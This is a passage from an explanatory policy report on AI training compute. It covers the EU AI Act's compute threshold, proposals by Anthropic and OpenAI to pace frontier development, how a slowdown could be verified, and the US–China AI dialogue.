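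Adopting Chinese models has its own risks. Luong cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to cyber risks than comparable American ones. Chinese models may also censor political topics, and a country that uses them through a Chinese company's servers exposes its data. Running the models on local hardware avoids that exposure but requires chips. Anthropic fears that Huawei and Alibaba will fill poorer countries with cheap data centres, but it says the two companies could spare chips for this only if American chips met demand inside China. Export controls on chips therefore limit China's exports of data centres much more than its exports of models.

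Middle-sized countries could gain substantial training capacity by pooling their money. If five partners each spent €3 billion, the amount Mistral raised in September, they could buy about 250,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At the rate per chip that Mistral achieved with Large 4, the chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about six weeks. A run ten times that size would take about 15 months, so the partners would still trail the leading developers, whose training runs would have kept growing. The partners would also have to agree on where to put the chips, what to train and whose language gets priority.

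Governments can combine these options. For example, a country can run a Chinese model on American chips and train a small model for its own language.

### The EU's compute threshold

Lawmakers also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

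Whether DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds the Act's threshold depends on how its compute is counted. The simple formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3% below the threshold. But the threshold applies to cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, and post-training probably puts V4-Pro above it, at perhaps 1.14 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mistral Large 4, at about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is too close to the threshold for an outsider to tell which side it falls on. Kimi K3 exceeds it if Moonshot used at least 16 trillion tokens.

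The difference matters to companies that publish their weights, because the Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties only if they don't pose systemic risk. Even a "confident" estimate from public figures may be wrong by a factor of three, so regulators depend on developers to report their own totals in close cases. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, and a developer can argue that a model above it doesn't pose one.

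The capability a model needs to reach a fixed compute threshold rises every year. If efficiency triples annually, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train when the Act came into force in August 2024 would take about 8 × 10²³ in December 2026. By then, a model trained just below the threshold could be far more capable than those the drafters had in mind, so the Act's compute test will miss some models that would have worried them. The test's practical advantage is that developers can predict a model's training compute before they have a model to evaluate.

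### Proposals to pace the frontier

The estimated gap with China also affects how much a slowdown would hurt the United States. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gave details in a second essay on 30 November. Anthropic has delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei says the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

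Amodei wants Congress to make the wait 60 to 90 days for every developer and to let the government halt models that are too dangerous, The Business Times' *Beyond our control* reports. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They also want common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster competitors, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

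A six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, or about 12% of a 12-month one. A 90-day delay would use up half of the shorter lead or a quarter of the longer one. Developers would actually lose less time than this, because they could continue research with older models, but they would lose it again with each new frontier model.

A longer pause makes the estimate of the compute gap more important. With equally good methods and no distillation, a sevenfold gap gives American developers a lead of 8.6 months, and a 22-fold gap gives them 13.7 months. If they stopped for six months and Chinese developers didn't, their lead would shrink to less than three months with the sevenfold gap and nearly eight with the 22-fold gap. Both gaps are compatible with the public evidence, so two officials with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether a pause is safe.

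Amodei tries to reduce this risk by combining a slowdown with tighter export controls. He supports three bills, including one to track Nvidia chips abroad, which lawmakers are trying to add to a defence bill. This makes sense for the United States, since a longer lead would leave more time for safety. It is less attractive to China, which would have to accept fewer chips while the United States slowed down but stayed ahead.

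Chinese experts rejected OpenAI and Anthropic's call to slow AI development at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters more than anything else and that restrictions should apply only to systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting powerful people with interests at stake set the pace, but he favoured safety standards and mandatory incident reports like those in aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on the forum. The speakers supported safety cooperation with the United States.

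Critics elsewhere object to the plan for opposing reasons. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly short. If AI took six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, he reasons, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, thinks the rules would let the largest developers shut out smaller ones.

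### Verifying a slowdown

A binding agreement would need a way to check that both sides were complying. Very large training runs are hard to hide. At the speed Mistral achieved with Large 4, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about 250,000 chips and more than 600 megawatts of power. Satellite images and sales records could plausibly reveal a site that large. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be easier to hide because it needs only about 4,000 such chips and 10 megawatts for two months. Even at a large site, power use alone doesn't show whether the chips are training a model or serving customers.

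Waiting periods are harder to verify than training runs, because measurements taken outside a data centre can't show what research a model is helping with. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei proposes placing independent assessors inside companies with the same access as employees. This might work in the United States, but it would cover Chinese developers only if Beijing also admitted assessors, and each government would have to trust that the assessors weren't spies.

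### The US–China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks but have not agreed to limit training. After Xi visited Washington in September, both announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They use different names for the dialogue, as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows, because the White House calls AI "super intelligence" and China doesn't.

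Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri similarly argues in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US–China AI dialogue should discuss next") that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Shared tests would be a modest step towards pacing, because each side could learn how capable the other's models are without either revealing how much compute it used.

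Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new US rule on remote access took effect. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this agreement, and according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. Trump also said at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which makes a joint limit on training unlikely for now.

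Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng were due to lead the next round of the dialogue on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins"). It is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
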